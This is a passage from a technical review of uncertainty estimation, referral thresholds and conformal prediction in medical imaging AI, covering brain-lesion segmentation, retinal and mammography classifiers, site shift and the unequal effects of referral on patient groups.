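| nlp_logix | 3 | 0.77 | 7 |
| nic-vicorob | 4 | 0.77 | 11 |
| ipmi-bern | 9 | 0.69 | 1 |
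| achilles | 11 | 0.63 | 3 |
| knight | 15 | 0.70 | 4 |

Two human observers who outlined the training scans had Dice scores of 0.77 and 0.79 against the reference masks. The best programs were therefore about as accurate as these observers, but three of the top four were noticeably less consistent between scanners. Kuijf and colleagues conclude that not all the programs generalise to new scanners.

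Consistency alone is not a reason to choose a method, because a program that does equally badly everywhere also ranks well. The knight program, which ranked fourth for consistency, found only 25% of individual lesions. The test was also fairly mild, because both new scanners were in the Amsterdam hospital that had supplied training scans. Each new scanner contributed only ten images.

Combining masks from the top four teams matched the winner's Dice of 0.80 and gave more consistent results across scanners than any single team's masks. Small lesions remained difficult for every program. The winner found 94% of the larger lesions and 76% of the smaller ones, the smallest gap among the twenty programs.

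### Multiple sclerosis lesions in Shifts 2.0

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents a test of both accuracy and uncertainty. The task is to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans from six locations, two of which supplied no training data.

| Location | Scanner | Training scans | Test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens Verio, 3 tesla | 8 | 5 |
| Bordeaux | GE Discovery, 3 tesla | 5 | 2 |
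| Lyon | Siemens Aera, 1.5 tesla, and Philips Ingenia, 3 tesla | 10 | 17 |
| Best | Philips, 3 tesla | 10 | 9 |
| Ljubljana | Siemens Magnetom, 3 tesla | 0 | 25 |
| Lausanne | Siemens Magnetom Trio, 3 tesla | 0 | 74 |

Another seven scans from the four training locations were used to choose settings. The Ljubljana scans are public so that researchers can develop methods with them, while the Lausanne scans are hidden and used for the final test. The locations differ in their scanners and in the number of experts who outlined the lesions, which was seven at each French centre and two or three elsewhere. Local instructions for outlining also varied.

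The researchers trained five plain U-Nets (the standard network for segmentation), five U-Nets with dropout, and five UNETRs, which replace part of the U-Net with a transformer. For the plain U-Net and UNETR, they compared the average performance of the five individual networks with that of an ensemble of all five. For the dropout U-Net, they compared a single pass with Monte Carlo dropout, which used five passes through the same network.

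The Dice score was adjusted because ordinary Dice tends to be higher in patients with more lesions. To evaluate the uncertainty estimates, the most uncertain voxels in each scan were replaced with the correct labels, a few at a time, and the error was recalculated after each step. The error-retention score is the average error across these steps, so lower is better. It improves if the model makes fewer mistakes or if its mistakes are among the most uncertain voxels.

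| Model | Adjusted Dice (%), training locations → Lausanne | Error-retention score, training locations → Lausanne |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single | 67.6 → 55.8 | 2.77 → 9.87 |
| U-Net with dropout, single pass | 63.9 → 54.4 | 2.66 → 9.71 |
| UNETR, single | 69.3 → 56.8 | 1.95 → 6.47 |
| U-Net ensemble | 68.9 → 57.5 | 1.76 → 7.40 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.8 → 50.1 | 2.52 → 7.89 |
| UNETR ensemble | 71.4 → 59.5 | 0.63 → 2.88 |

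Every model scored 9 to 13 Dice points lower in Lausanne than at the training locations. Ensembles and transformers raised accuracy in both settings but did not narrow the gap. The UNETR ensemble had by far the best error-retention score, but its score in Lausanne was about the same as a single U-Net's at the training locations.

The uncertainty ranking probably deteriorated too. For the UNETR ensemble, the error before any correction (100 minus the adjusted Dice) rose 1.4-fold, from 28.6 to 40.5, while the error-retention score rose 4.6-fold. This is only suggestive, because more wrong voxels take longer to correct, which raises the score even with a perfect ranking.

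Monte Carlo dropout was less accurate in Lausanne than a single pass through the same networks, but it had a better error-retention score. Malinin and colleagues saw the same pattern in Ljubljana and take it as evidence that a less accurate system can compete if its uncertainty is informative. They also used different uncertainty scores in the comparison, with entropy for single passes and a measure of disagreement for the others.

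The error-retention score assumes that someone corrects voxels one at a time in order of uncertainty, which no clinician would do. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show voxel uncertainty to clinicians without distracting them.

### Uncertainty for whole lesions

Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022) shifted uncertainty measurement from voxels to lesions in *Novel Structural-Scale Uncertainty Measures and Error Retention Curves*. They trained five U-Nets on the Shifts data and tested them on 58 patients, 33 from the training locations and 25 from a new centre with a different scanner.

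Earlier work had found that voxel uncertainty is highest along the borders of lesions. It can therefore show where an outline is doubtful but says less about whether the lesion is real. The researchers proposed a score that uses only the masks:

lesion uncertainty = 1 − average of (shared voxels / voxels in either mask)

Here a lesion's uncertainty is one minus the average overlap between each network's mask and the ensemble's. The overlap is the number of voxels the two masks share divided by the number they cover together. For example, masks of 500 and 400 voxels that share 300 cover 600 together, so their overlap is 0.5. If four networks each have an overlap of 0.8 and the fifth does not find the lesion, the average is 0.64 and the uncertainty is 0.36.

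The choice of measure hardly mattered for voxels. All six scored between 98.4 and 98.5, compared with 79.7 for random ordering and 99.9 for perfect ordering.

The researchers removed the most uncertain lesions first and tracked how well the remaining ones matched the experts' outlines. They counted a lesion as correct only if more than a quarter of the voxels in either its mask or the expert's were in both. The mask-based score reached 42.65 and the average entropy of a lesion's voxels reached 42.60. The mask-based score did better in statistical tests, but the difference is too small to matter in a clinic. Scores that summed logarithms over the lesion generally did worst, as expected from their dependence on lesion size.

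Even a perfect ranking would have scored only 43.22. One reason is that a lesion the model missed has no uncertainty score, so it stays an error however many of the outlined lesions a clinician checks. Molchanova and colleagues also pooled the patients from old and new centres, so their results do not show whether the lesion scores were worse at the new centre.

### Lesions missing from both the mask and the uncertainty map

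A missed lesion can still show up as a patch of uncertain voxels. In *Uncertainty quantification for White Matter Hyperintensity segmentation detects silent failures* (2024), Philps, Valdés Hernández and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained on scans of 250 people from one 1.5-tesla scanner in Edinburgh and tested on the 60 public scans from the competition described above, which came from three 3-tesla scanners in other cities.

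The researchers compared a single U-Net's entropy with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and several other methods, including the stochastic segmentation network. This network learns which voxels tend to change together, so each sample it produces is a complete, plausible mask. On the new scanners, an ensemble of stochastic segmentation networks reached a Dice score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the single U-Net, and cut the average error in lesion volume from 50% to 44%.

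The best of the ensemble's ten sampled masks for each patient had an average volume error of only 12%. A clinician who could choose among several masks might get a much better result, but the researchers identified the best mask by comparing it with the correct answer, so a clinician would need expertise to find it.

To compare the uncertainty maps fairly, Philps and colleagues set each method's threshold so that its uncertain voxels overlapped with its errors to the same degree. Under every method, 30% to 50% of lesions were then silent errors, meaning they were missing from the mask and not marked as uncertain. The paper's text gives this as a share of all lesions, but a figure caption describes it as a share of the lesions missing from the mask, which would make the share of all lesions smaller. The single U-Net had the most silent errors, so the other methods reduced them, consistent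 with the paper's title.

The rate was similar on the Edinburgh scans and on those from the new scanners, so the main cause is probably the size of the lesions, not the change of scanner. Most of the undetected lesions had fewer than 10 voxels. Lowering the threshold reveals more of them but also marks large areas of correctly segmented voxels as uncertain. Small, isolated lesions matter clinically because they can be a sign that the disease is spreading.

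Philps and colleagues also used uncertainty to predict the Fazekas score, clinicians' 0-to-3 rating of the amount of white matter disease. For disease deep in the white matter, a classifier that used only lesion volume had a balanced accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.74 for one that also used the location and shape of the lesions and the uncertainty map. Accuracy seemed to fall sharply on a further cohort of 65 patients, but the researchers traced the drop to differences in how raters assigned the scores. Labelling changes can also be mistaken for model failure with chest X-rays.

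### Choosing which scans to refer

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of giving each scan a single confidence score, including mask agreement and average entropy, on several organs. The table lists the study's five sets of three-dimensional scans. A sixth set contained two-dimensional images with artificial distortions.

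| Task | Test scans like the training data | Shifted test scans | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, MRI | 60 | 390 | Scanner manufacturer |
| Prostate, MRI | 6 | 86 | Institution |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 50 | 50 | More low-grade tumours |
| Covid-19 in the lungs, CT | 39 | 70 | Institution |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 122 | 0 | Nothing |

A segmentation can be partly right, so the researchers measured each mask's error as 1 minus its Dice score, instead of counting errors as they would for diagnoses. They averaged this error over the retained scans. If four masks have Dice scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average error is 0.25, and referring the scan with the lowest score reduces it to 0.13. The researchers then averaged the retained error over all referral rates.

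Mask agreement in an ensemble of five networks was consistently the best score and often gave a nearly perfect ranking. Mask agreement with Monte Carlo dropout was a close second, which is useful for developers who lack the resources to train several networks. The average entropy of a single network was clearly better than random referral only on the heart and prostate scans. On Covid-19 and kidney tumours, the average retained error was more than 0.1 lower with ensemble mask agreement than with single-network average entropy.

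Part of that gain comes from the ensemble's better masks. The choice of score also matters, because mask agreement beat average entropy even when both scores came from the same ensemble and so applied to the same masks.

Mask agreement and the measure of error both use Dice, which could have favoured mask agreement. When Zenk and colleagues instead measured errors by the distance between outlines, mask agreement still did best overall, though the ranking of methods was slightly less stable. They pooled home and shifted scans in each test, so they do not report a separate result for new sites. However, 87% of the heart scans and 93% of the prostate scans came from manufacturers or institutions absent from training, so the heart and prostate results mostly describe new sites.

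They also tried several ways to improve on the average. Leaving out voxels near the edge of the mask, or using only the least confident block of voxels, gave small improvements that varied by organ. Training a second model to predict the Dice score from features of the uncertainty map helped on most tasks but failed badly on the prostate, which had only 26 training scans.

Another method measured how far a scan's internal features lay from those of the training scans. It was the best at recognising shifted scans on most tasks, but not among the best at finding bad masks. The thyroid networks showed the same difference between detecting a new site and detecting errors.

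Mask agreement can detect errors only if the networks fail in different ways. Some of the prostate scans from other institutions used a coil placed in the rectum, which no training scan had. The masks for these scans were often badly wrong, but the five networks tended to disagree, so the score could flag the failures. On one kidney scan, all five networks marked the same region outside the kidneys, and the score stayed high. That scan came from the same collection as the training data, so errors of this kind can go undetected even without a change of hospital.

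### Combining existing software packages

Networks with the same design and training data may share mistakes, so a hospital could instead compare programs that work in different ways. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*. The hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and some forms of epilepsy, and several software packages can outline it on MRI.

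The researchers compared five segmentation packages. InnerEye and FastSurfer are neural networks, while HippoSeg, FreeSurfer and ASHS match each scan to reference brains that experts have outlined. They tested the packages on 30 people from a multi-site North American Alzheimer's study, and on 21 dementia patients and 8 epilepsy patients from London. Combining InnerEye, FastSurfer and HippoSeg was as accurate as combining all five.

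For each hippocampus, the researchers averaged the probabilities from the three packages and calculated an uncertainty score over the region marked by at least one package, plus a one-voxel margin. This keeps the rest of the brain from diluting the score. They counted a mask as a failure if its Dice was below 0.82.

Entropy flagged about 35% of the masks for review, including 91.7% of the failures. Of the flagged masks, 44.2% were real failures. At these rates, 100 masks would include about 17 failures. Referral would catch 15 or 16 of them and leave one or two among the 65 retained masks, a failure rate of about 2%. Scores based on variance or disagreement flagged fewer masks, about 26%, but caught only 83% of the failures.

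These referral results are strong, but they come from very few cases. The researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset using 30% of its masks and tested it on the other 70%, which left roughly 80 test masks and about a dozen failures. Setting each threshold required manual outlines from the same dataset, which a hospital would have to produce for itself. The data were also not equally new to every package, because InnerEye had been trained on other participants in the same Alzheimer's study.

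The researchers did not compare the three packages with an ensemble of similar networks, so it is unclear how much the variety of methods helped.

Uncertainty also rose when people moved during the scan. In a separate public dataset, volunteers lay still for one scan and nodded during two others, and neuroradiologists rated the quality of each image. Uncertainty was higher for scans rated unusable than for those rated medium, but did not differ significantly between medium and good scans. The uncertainty score could therefore help staff notice a scan that needs repeating, but would probably miss milder movement.

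Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues point out that a review rate of 35% saves time only if checking and correcting a flagged mask is quicker than outlining the hippocampus by hand, but they did not time either task.

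## Referral thresholds carried over to a new site

The hippocampus study set a separate uncertainty threshold for each dataset, using masks that experts drew by hand. A hospital that buys a finished product usually gets one threshold, which the developer chose using its own images. Most of the studies described so far avoided this problem by referring a chosen share of the whole test set. That tests how well the model ranks cases by uncertainty, but a fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking is good.

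### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose a model gets 100 of every 1,000 images wrong, and at every hospital those mistakes are among the 200 images with the lowest confidence. At the developer's hospital, those 200 images are the only ones with a confidence below 0.80, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.80 and referral catches every mistake. At another hospital, blurrier images lower all the scores, and 500 images fall below 0.80. Referral still catches every mistake, but clinicians read 300 more images than they need to. At a third hospital, a scanner with stronger contrast raises all the scores, and only 50 images fall below 0.80. At least 50 mistakes are then among the 950 retained images, an error rate of at least about 5.3%.

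Fixed thresholds sometimes transfer to new sites. Dolezal and colleagues' lung cancer system kept the thresholds from its training data and was still far more accurate on the cases it did not refer at outside hospitals.

### A 95% accuracy target in Bangladesh

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) tests a fixed threshold on photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers trained three networks on 3,059 photographs from two eye hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh, and averaged their predictions. The model classifies each photograph as healthy or as one of eight eye diseases, and its confidence is the highest of the nine probabilities. Before training, they removed 942 photographs because identical copies had different diagnoses.

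They set the confidence threshold on 655 other Faridpur photographs, aiming for 95% accuracy on retained cases, then applied it unchanged to two public collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. The table also includes the share of errors caught, calculated from the published figures.

| Photographs | Accuracy, no referral | Referral rate | Accuracy on retained cases | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
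| Faridpur test set (656) | 90.9% | 12% | 94.7% | 49% |
| JSIEC (260) | 77.3% | 33% | 85.0% | 56% |
| RFMiD (1,300) | 57.5% | 41% | 66.5% | 53% |

The threshold almost met its target in Faridpur. On RFMiD, the model referred more than three times as large a share of the photographs, yet it was wrong on about 257 of the 767 it retained. A hospital that watched only its referral rate would notice the change but might assume that the extra referrals were making the system safer.

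The threshold was only part of the problem. On RFMiD, the model referred about the right number of photographs but often the wrong ones. A perfect ranking could have reached 95% accuracy by referring about 39% of the photographs, slightly fewer than the model did. A stricter threshold would raise accuracy, but to reach even 90%, the model would have to refer 86% of the RFMiD photographs and 48% of the JSIEC ones.

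RFMiD may exaggerate the problem. The researchers used only photographs whose labels exactly matched one of the model's diagnoses. This left no glaucoma cases, so every "glaucoma" answer counted as an error. When they restricted the model to the seven diagnoses present in the collection, it reached 90% accuracy by referring 48% of the photographs. A real clinic could not restrict the model this way, because some of its patients would have glaucoma.

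### Glaucoma specificity on REFUGE

The same study also tested the threshold between diagnoses, which is different from the referral threshold. Sourav and colleagues used REFUGE, a public collection in which 80 of the 800 labelled photographs show glaucoma. They improved the model by adding a network that analyses the optic disc, where glaucoma damage is visible. Before computing any predictions for REFUGE, they fixed the rule that glaucoma would be diagnosed if its probability was higher than that of "healthy".

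The model detected 76 of the 80 glaucoma cases, a sensitivity of 95.0%. But it gave false alarms for 424 of the 720 healthy eyes, so its specificity, the share of healthy eyes correctly identified, was only 41.1%, compared with 92.7% in Faridpur. Without the optic disc network, specificity was 23.8%.

The model still ranked the eyes well, with an AUC of 0.885. A threshold chosen on the REFUGE photographs could have achieved 90% specificity with 70% sensitivity. That would have cut false alarms from 424 to 72 but raised missed glaucoma cases from 4 to 24, so a hospital would have to decide which error matters more. Choosing a threshold for 90% specificity on Faridpur photographs lowered specificity on REFUGE to 26.4%, probably because the original rule already exceeded 90% in Faridpur, so the new threshold was looser.

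On another glaucoma collection, G1020, the AUC was about 0.51, close to guessing, so no threshold could have helped.

A misplaced diagnostic threshold also undermines referral by uncertainty, because false alarms that score far above the old threshold are assigned low uncertainty. Split referral reduces this problem. Changing the diagnostic threshold is also a useful control for claims about uncertainty. Mardhani points out that if an ordinary model can eliminate missed disease just by lowering this threshold, the same result from a Bayesian model doesn't show that its uncertainty was responsible. A fair comparison also counts false alarms and the number of images clinicians have to read.

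### Correcting for a different disease rate

A threshold may fail at a new site because disease frequency differs there. Several methods estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions on unlabelled local images and adjust the probabilities to match. Sourav and colleagues measured the effect on referral by the excess retained error, the amount (in thousandths) by which the average retained error exceeds that of a perfect ranking.

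| Averaged three-network model | Excess error before correction | Excess error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| JSIEC, nine diagnoses allowed | 68 | 41 |
| JSIEC, seven diagnoses allowed | 56 | 36 |
| RFMiD, nine diagnoses allowed | 166 | 178 |
| RFMiD, seven diagnoses allowed | 58 | 85 |

The correction improved the ranking on JSIEC for all eight models. On RFMiD with seven diagnoses allowed, it worsened the ranking for six of them. It also generally lowered the accuracy of the averaged model, but raised the accuracy of one single network by 8.5 percentage points.

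These methods assume that a healthy eye looks the same at both sites, and the REFUGE counts show what can happen if it does not. In Faridpur, the model called 93.3% of glaucoma cases and 7.3% of healthy eyes "glaucoma". On REFUGE, it called 500 of 800 eyes "glaucoma", or 62.5%. If only the disease rate had changed, the new rate would be

(0.625 − 0.073) / (0.933 − 0.073) = 0.64

The true rate is 10%. A correction based on this estimate would make the model even more likely to diagnose glaucoma.

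### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee. It gives each image a set of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. A simple referral system accepts the model's answer when the set has one diagnosis and sends the image to a clinician when it has two or more.

To set the threshold, the developer takes 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the right diagnosis, and the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. The set for a new image includes every diagnosis whose score, calculated the same way, is at or below the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its right diagnosis is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance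 of being among the lowest 90, which would put the right diagnosis in the set, however accurate the network is.

The argument holds only if the new image is interchangeable with the calibration images, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If a new scanner makes the network give lower probabilities to correct diagnoses, their scores rise and more than 10% of them exceed the threshold.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on lymph-node tissue. They trained networks on three hospitals in Camelyon17 and calibrated them on 1,000 tiles. The coverage guarantee held on new tiles from the same hospitals but not on tiles from the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 tiles from the new hospitals restored it. The guarantee also failed when they changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy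 tiles from the original three hospitals.

The guarantee covers all the sets, so the error rate can be higher among the diagnoses that stand without review. Suppose that 80% of images get only the right diagnosis, 10% get both possible diagnoses and are referred, and 10% get only the wrong diagnosis. The 90% guarantee holds, but 11% of the retained diagnoses (10 of 90) are wrong. The guarantee also holds if 90% of images get both diagnoses and 10% get only the wrong one, but then every retained diagnosis is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore recommend a different method for referral, which directly bounds the error rate of the retained cases but still requires calibration cases that resemble the new patients.

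### Other tests of conformal thresholds

In mammography, training on images from many hospitals did not preserve the coverage guarantee at a new one. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, developed a model on 108,230 mammograms from 33 sites to rate breast density in four categories. On 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, the prediction sets were larger than on the original sites but missed the right category more often. Clinicians there would have had to read more images and would still have been less protected from errors.

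Conformal methods can also bound errors in segmentation. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested this with a network that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs, using three public collections taken with different cameras. The threshold was supposed to keep the average share of missed vessel pixels below 15%, but at a harder site the network missed 27%. The collections are small. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which uses the same three, gives their sizes as 40, 20 and 28 photographs, the last from children.

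Two common fixes failed in that test. Recalibrating the probabilities kept the pixels in the same order, so the new threshold selected exactly the same ones. Importance weighting failed because a classifier could tell the sites' images apart perfectly, meaning no images from the original site were similar enough to the new site's to be useful.

Labelling six local photographs was enough to restore the guarantee at both shifted sites. Six is also the minimum for a 15% limit under the standard method, which adds 1 / (n + 1) to the average error on n photographs to allow for a small sample. This addition is 16.7% with five photographs and 14.3% with six. Because six photographs leave almost no room under the limit for the average error itself, the threshold has to be very cautious and will probably mark many doubtful pixels as vessel.

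The most encouraging conformal results for referral come from prostate biopsies. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) trained a system on 7,788 biopsies and tested it on new ones from the same laboratory and scanner. Flagging 175 of 794 predictions (22%) as unreliable left 1 error in cancer diagnosis instead of 14. On unusual types of prostate tissue, the system flagged 80% of cases, which left 3 errors instead of 44. Only about 36 of those cases were retained, so their error rate was about 8%, compared with 0.2% for the retained ordinary biopsies.

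### How many more images clinicians would read

With the fixed threshold, clinicians would read about 120 of every 1,000 photographs in Faridpur, 330 in JSIEC and 410 in RFMiD.

Sadib and colleagues' thyroid system referred about twice as large a share of outside images as of home images. They also tried four other sets of home thresholds on the outside images. Each set had its own probability thresholds and allowed a different share of home images to pass the limit on disagreement between networks.

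| Share of home images passing the disagreement limit | Outside images sent to a radiologist | Biopsy recommendations that were cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.7% | 76.6% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| 95% | 73.9% | 77.3% |

Loosening the limit on disagreement did not always reduce referrals, because the probability thresholds also changed. None of the five sets met the target that 95% of biopsy recommendations turn out to be cancer.

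With the 80% setting, the share of recommended biopsies that were for cancers fell from 95.1% on the home images to 62.4% on the outside collection. The outside collection's lower cancer rate alone would have reduced the share to about 83%. The other 20 points were lost because the system made worse decisions, recommending biopsies for 22% of the benign nodules, up from 10%, and for 58% of the cancers, down from 80%.

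False alarms among the retained cases also create work, but the referral rate does not include them. On REFUGE, 424 healthy people would have been sent to a glaucoma specialist.

High referral rates can occur without a change of site. Lu and colleagues raised agreement with radiologists from 0.61 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by leaving out the mammograms whose sets contained all four density categories. These made up 56% of the mammograms.

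All these figures come from stored images and give the number of images clinicians would have to read, not the time reading them would take. Sadib and colleagues say they did not measure radiologists' workload.

### Setting the threshold on local cases

A hospital can check a threshold before relying on it by running the model silently. The model stores its answer for each image, while clinicians read every image as usual without seeing those answers. Staff learn the referral rate within days but have to wait for confirmed diagnoses to measure its errors.

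The hospital can then divide its labelled cases into two groups, choose a new threshold on one and test it on the other, because a threshold looks better than it is when tested on the cases used to choose it. *TRUST* (2026) did this with a model that dismisses mammograms unlikely to show cancer. The researchers trained it on one collection, kept its weights fixed, chose the threshold on part of a second collection and measured the results on the rest. The model kept its advantage over a baseline, although the study tested only one outside collection.

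A hospital's archive can supply far more cases for setting a threshold than a few weeks of running the model silently. A San Francisco hospital analysed more than 114,000 archived mammograms to tune the thresholds of a model that selects women for same-day follow-up, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*. That model scores cancer risk, not uncertainty, but referral thresholds could be tuned the same way, provided the archived images come from the scanners now in use.

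Thresholds chosen on small samples are unstable. Sadib and colleagues repeated their procedure on five different splits of their home images, choosing the thresholds on 400 images each time. The probability below which the system advised against a biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images sent to a radiologist ranged from 23% to 39%.

### How many local cases are enough

Suppose a hospital checks n retained cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

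(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 retained images without an error. If the model refers 40% of images, the hospital has to process about 500 to get 300 retained ones. Each error found raises the number required.

| Errors found among retained cases | Retained cases needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
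| 2 | 630 |
| 5 | 1,050 |

A good system can easily fail the smallest test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases.

The same arithmetic limits how strict a threshold a hospital can justify. If it labels 1,000 cases and the threshold retains only 100 of them, even zero errors among those 100 would show only that the error rate is below 3%. In experiments by Mehrtens and colleagues, the accuracy they could guarantee fell at high referral rates because too few cases remained. They could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration tiles than with 1,000.

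To measure how often the system misses disease, the hospital has to count errors among diseased patients only. If 5% of 300 retained cases are diseased, the sample contains 15 diseased patients, and finding no errors among them is consistent with a miss rate of up to 18%. To show that the system misses fewer than 1% of diseased patients, the hospital needs about 300 of them, including those whose images the model refers. Finding that many takes about 3,000 patients if 10% have the disease and 30,000 if 1% do.

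In the thyroid study, the upper limit on the error rate depends on the denominator. The system advised against a biopsy in only six cases from the outside images, and all six nodules were benign. With so few cases, up to 39% of its recommendations against a biopsy could still be wrong. But the outside images included 236 cancers, and the system advised against a biopsy for none of them, so it would probably do so for fewer than 1.3% of similar cancers. It achieved this by almost never advising against a biopsy, which saves radiologists very little work.

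These calculations apply only to patients like those in the sample. A new scanner or a change in the kinds of patients the hospital examines would require a new sample.

### Comparing the new site's images with the training data

Labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs that need no diagnoses. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, propose the Fréchet Domain Distance. They trained ten models to find breast cancer in lymph-node slides. For each slide, a model takes the 64 tiles that most influenced its diagnosis and averages their features. The method then summarises the slides from each hospital by the mean μ and covariance matrix C of these averages, and calculates

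distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the average slide has moved, and the second measures changes in how the slides vary. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

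The researchers compared this distance with the actual drop in performance on 302 slides from a hospital in another country and on four subsets of those slides. The correlation was 0.70, so the distance accounted for about half of the variation in the drop. The correlation was only 0.45 for a deep ensemble's uncertainty and −0.29 for the change in a single model's average confidence, which made the latter useless as a warning.

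The distance cannot show whether a change is harmful. In the single-feature example, a mean that moves from 0 to −1 gives the same distance as one that moves to 1, although one change might make tumours easier to recognise and the other harder. The models in fact did better on the new hospital's ductal carcinomas than on their home slides. The distance also describes a group of slides, so it cannot help a hospital choose which slides to refer or where to set the threshold. A hospital could use it to decide whether to label a local sample urgently, but a low value is not a reason to skip labelling.

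Conformal prediction can also reveal a change of site. Olsson and colleagues used it to detect systematic differences that worsened predictions, from samples of 49 biopsies from another scanner and only 10 from another laboratory and scanner.

### Ranking models without local labels

A hospital may also have to choose between models before anyone has labelled its images. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) describes a test of one way to do this, using six models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays.

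The method sorts the new hospital's images by a model's predicted probability and divides them into groups. For each group, it trains two simple classifiers. The first is trained with every image in the group labelled healthy, plus known pneumonia cases from the home data, and the second with every image labelled pneumonia, plus known healthy cases. The method then tests both on labelled home images. If nearly all the images in the group are healthy, the first classifier does much better. If the group is mixed, the two do about equally well. The model's score is the average difference in performance between the two classifiers, so a model that separates the classes cleanly scores high.

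With a small final layer trained on home labels, the scores put the six models in almost the right order at a new hospital. The rank correlation was 0.943 for all three home collections, meaning one neighbouring pair was swapped. Ranking the models by their AUC on home images gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the scores were not always better. Their advantage was clearer when there were few labelled home images. With 50, the average correlation for one collection was 0.880 using the scores and 0.706 using home AUC.

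The test covered one disease and one new hospital. Larrea and colleagues also selected the new hospital's images so that pneumonia was as common as in the home data. This selection requires knowing the diagnoses, and it removed one of the changes a real hospital would face, a difference in how common the disease is.

The score predicts how the models rank by AUC, but not how often each one will be wrong, how well its confidence ranks its mistakes, or where to set its threshold. In *TRUST*, two models had almost the same AUC on the outside mammograms (0.721 and 0.718) but differed more clearly in how well they dismissed cases once each had a local threshold.

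## Unequal effects of referral on patient groups

A hospital that tests a referral system on its own cases usually calculates one referral rate and one error rate for all its patients. Both can look acceptable while the system works badly for one group, such as patients over 80 or people with dark skin.

Referral can harm a patient group in two ways. The model may refer the group's images more often, which can mean delays, costs and extra visits. It may also assign low uncertainty to its mistakes on the group, so that more of them go unreviewed. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies everyday photographs, measures these effects separately, using the share of a group's images that the model answers and the error rate among those answers.

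### More frequent referral

Suppose a threshold refers 45% of the images from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 15% of the images from everyone else. The overall referral rate is 18%, so the hospital would not notice the difference unless it calculated the rate for each group separately.

How much referral disadvantages a patient group depends on what it involves. If a radiologist reads the image the same day, the patient may lose nothing. If the patient has to see a specialist, the delay can be long. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, the median wait in Canada from a general practitioner's referral to treatment was 28.6 weeks in 2025.

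Patients whose images the model refers may also lose the benefit of its prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes systems that hide uncertain predictions from the person making the decision. It warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with few training examples, so these systems can widen existing gaps between groups.

However, making the model decide every case is not necessarily fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a model cannot always meet certain fairness criteria, including equal sensitivity and equal false alarm rates across groups, unless it can decline to answer.

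### More errors among the retained cases

The formula for retained error, e(1 − c) / (1 − r), applies to each group separately. Suppose the model refers 20% of the images in each of two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all cases (e) | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| Share of errors caught (c) | 70% | 20% | 34% |
| Retained error | 3% | 20% | 11.5% |

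Referral lowers the overall error rate on retained images but widens the gap between the groups from 12 to 17 percentage points. For group B, referral works no better than choosing images at random. If group B made up only a tenth of patients, referral would lower the overall error rate from 9.2% to 4.7%, making the system look even better.

Referral still helps group B somewhat, because clinicians read a fifth of its images. The chance that a patient in group B receives a silent error falls from 20% to 16%, while in group A it falls from 8% to 2.4%. On the Swedish pathology slides, patients with lobular breast cancer were in a position similar to group B's.

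### Five datasets with a misleading feature

Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in five datasets, each with a feature that usually appears with one answer but does not determine it. They divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the feature, then measured accuracy on the retained cases as the model abstained more often. The last column describes the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

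| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photographs | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photographs | Water bird or land bird? | Background | Rises a little, then falls |
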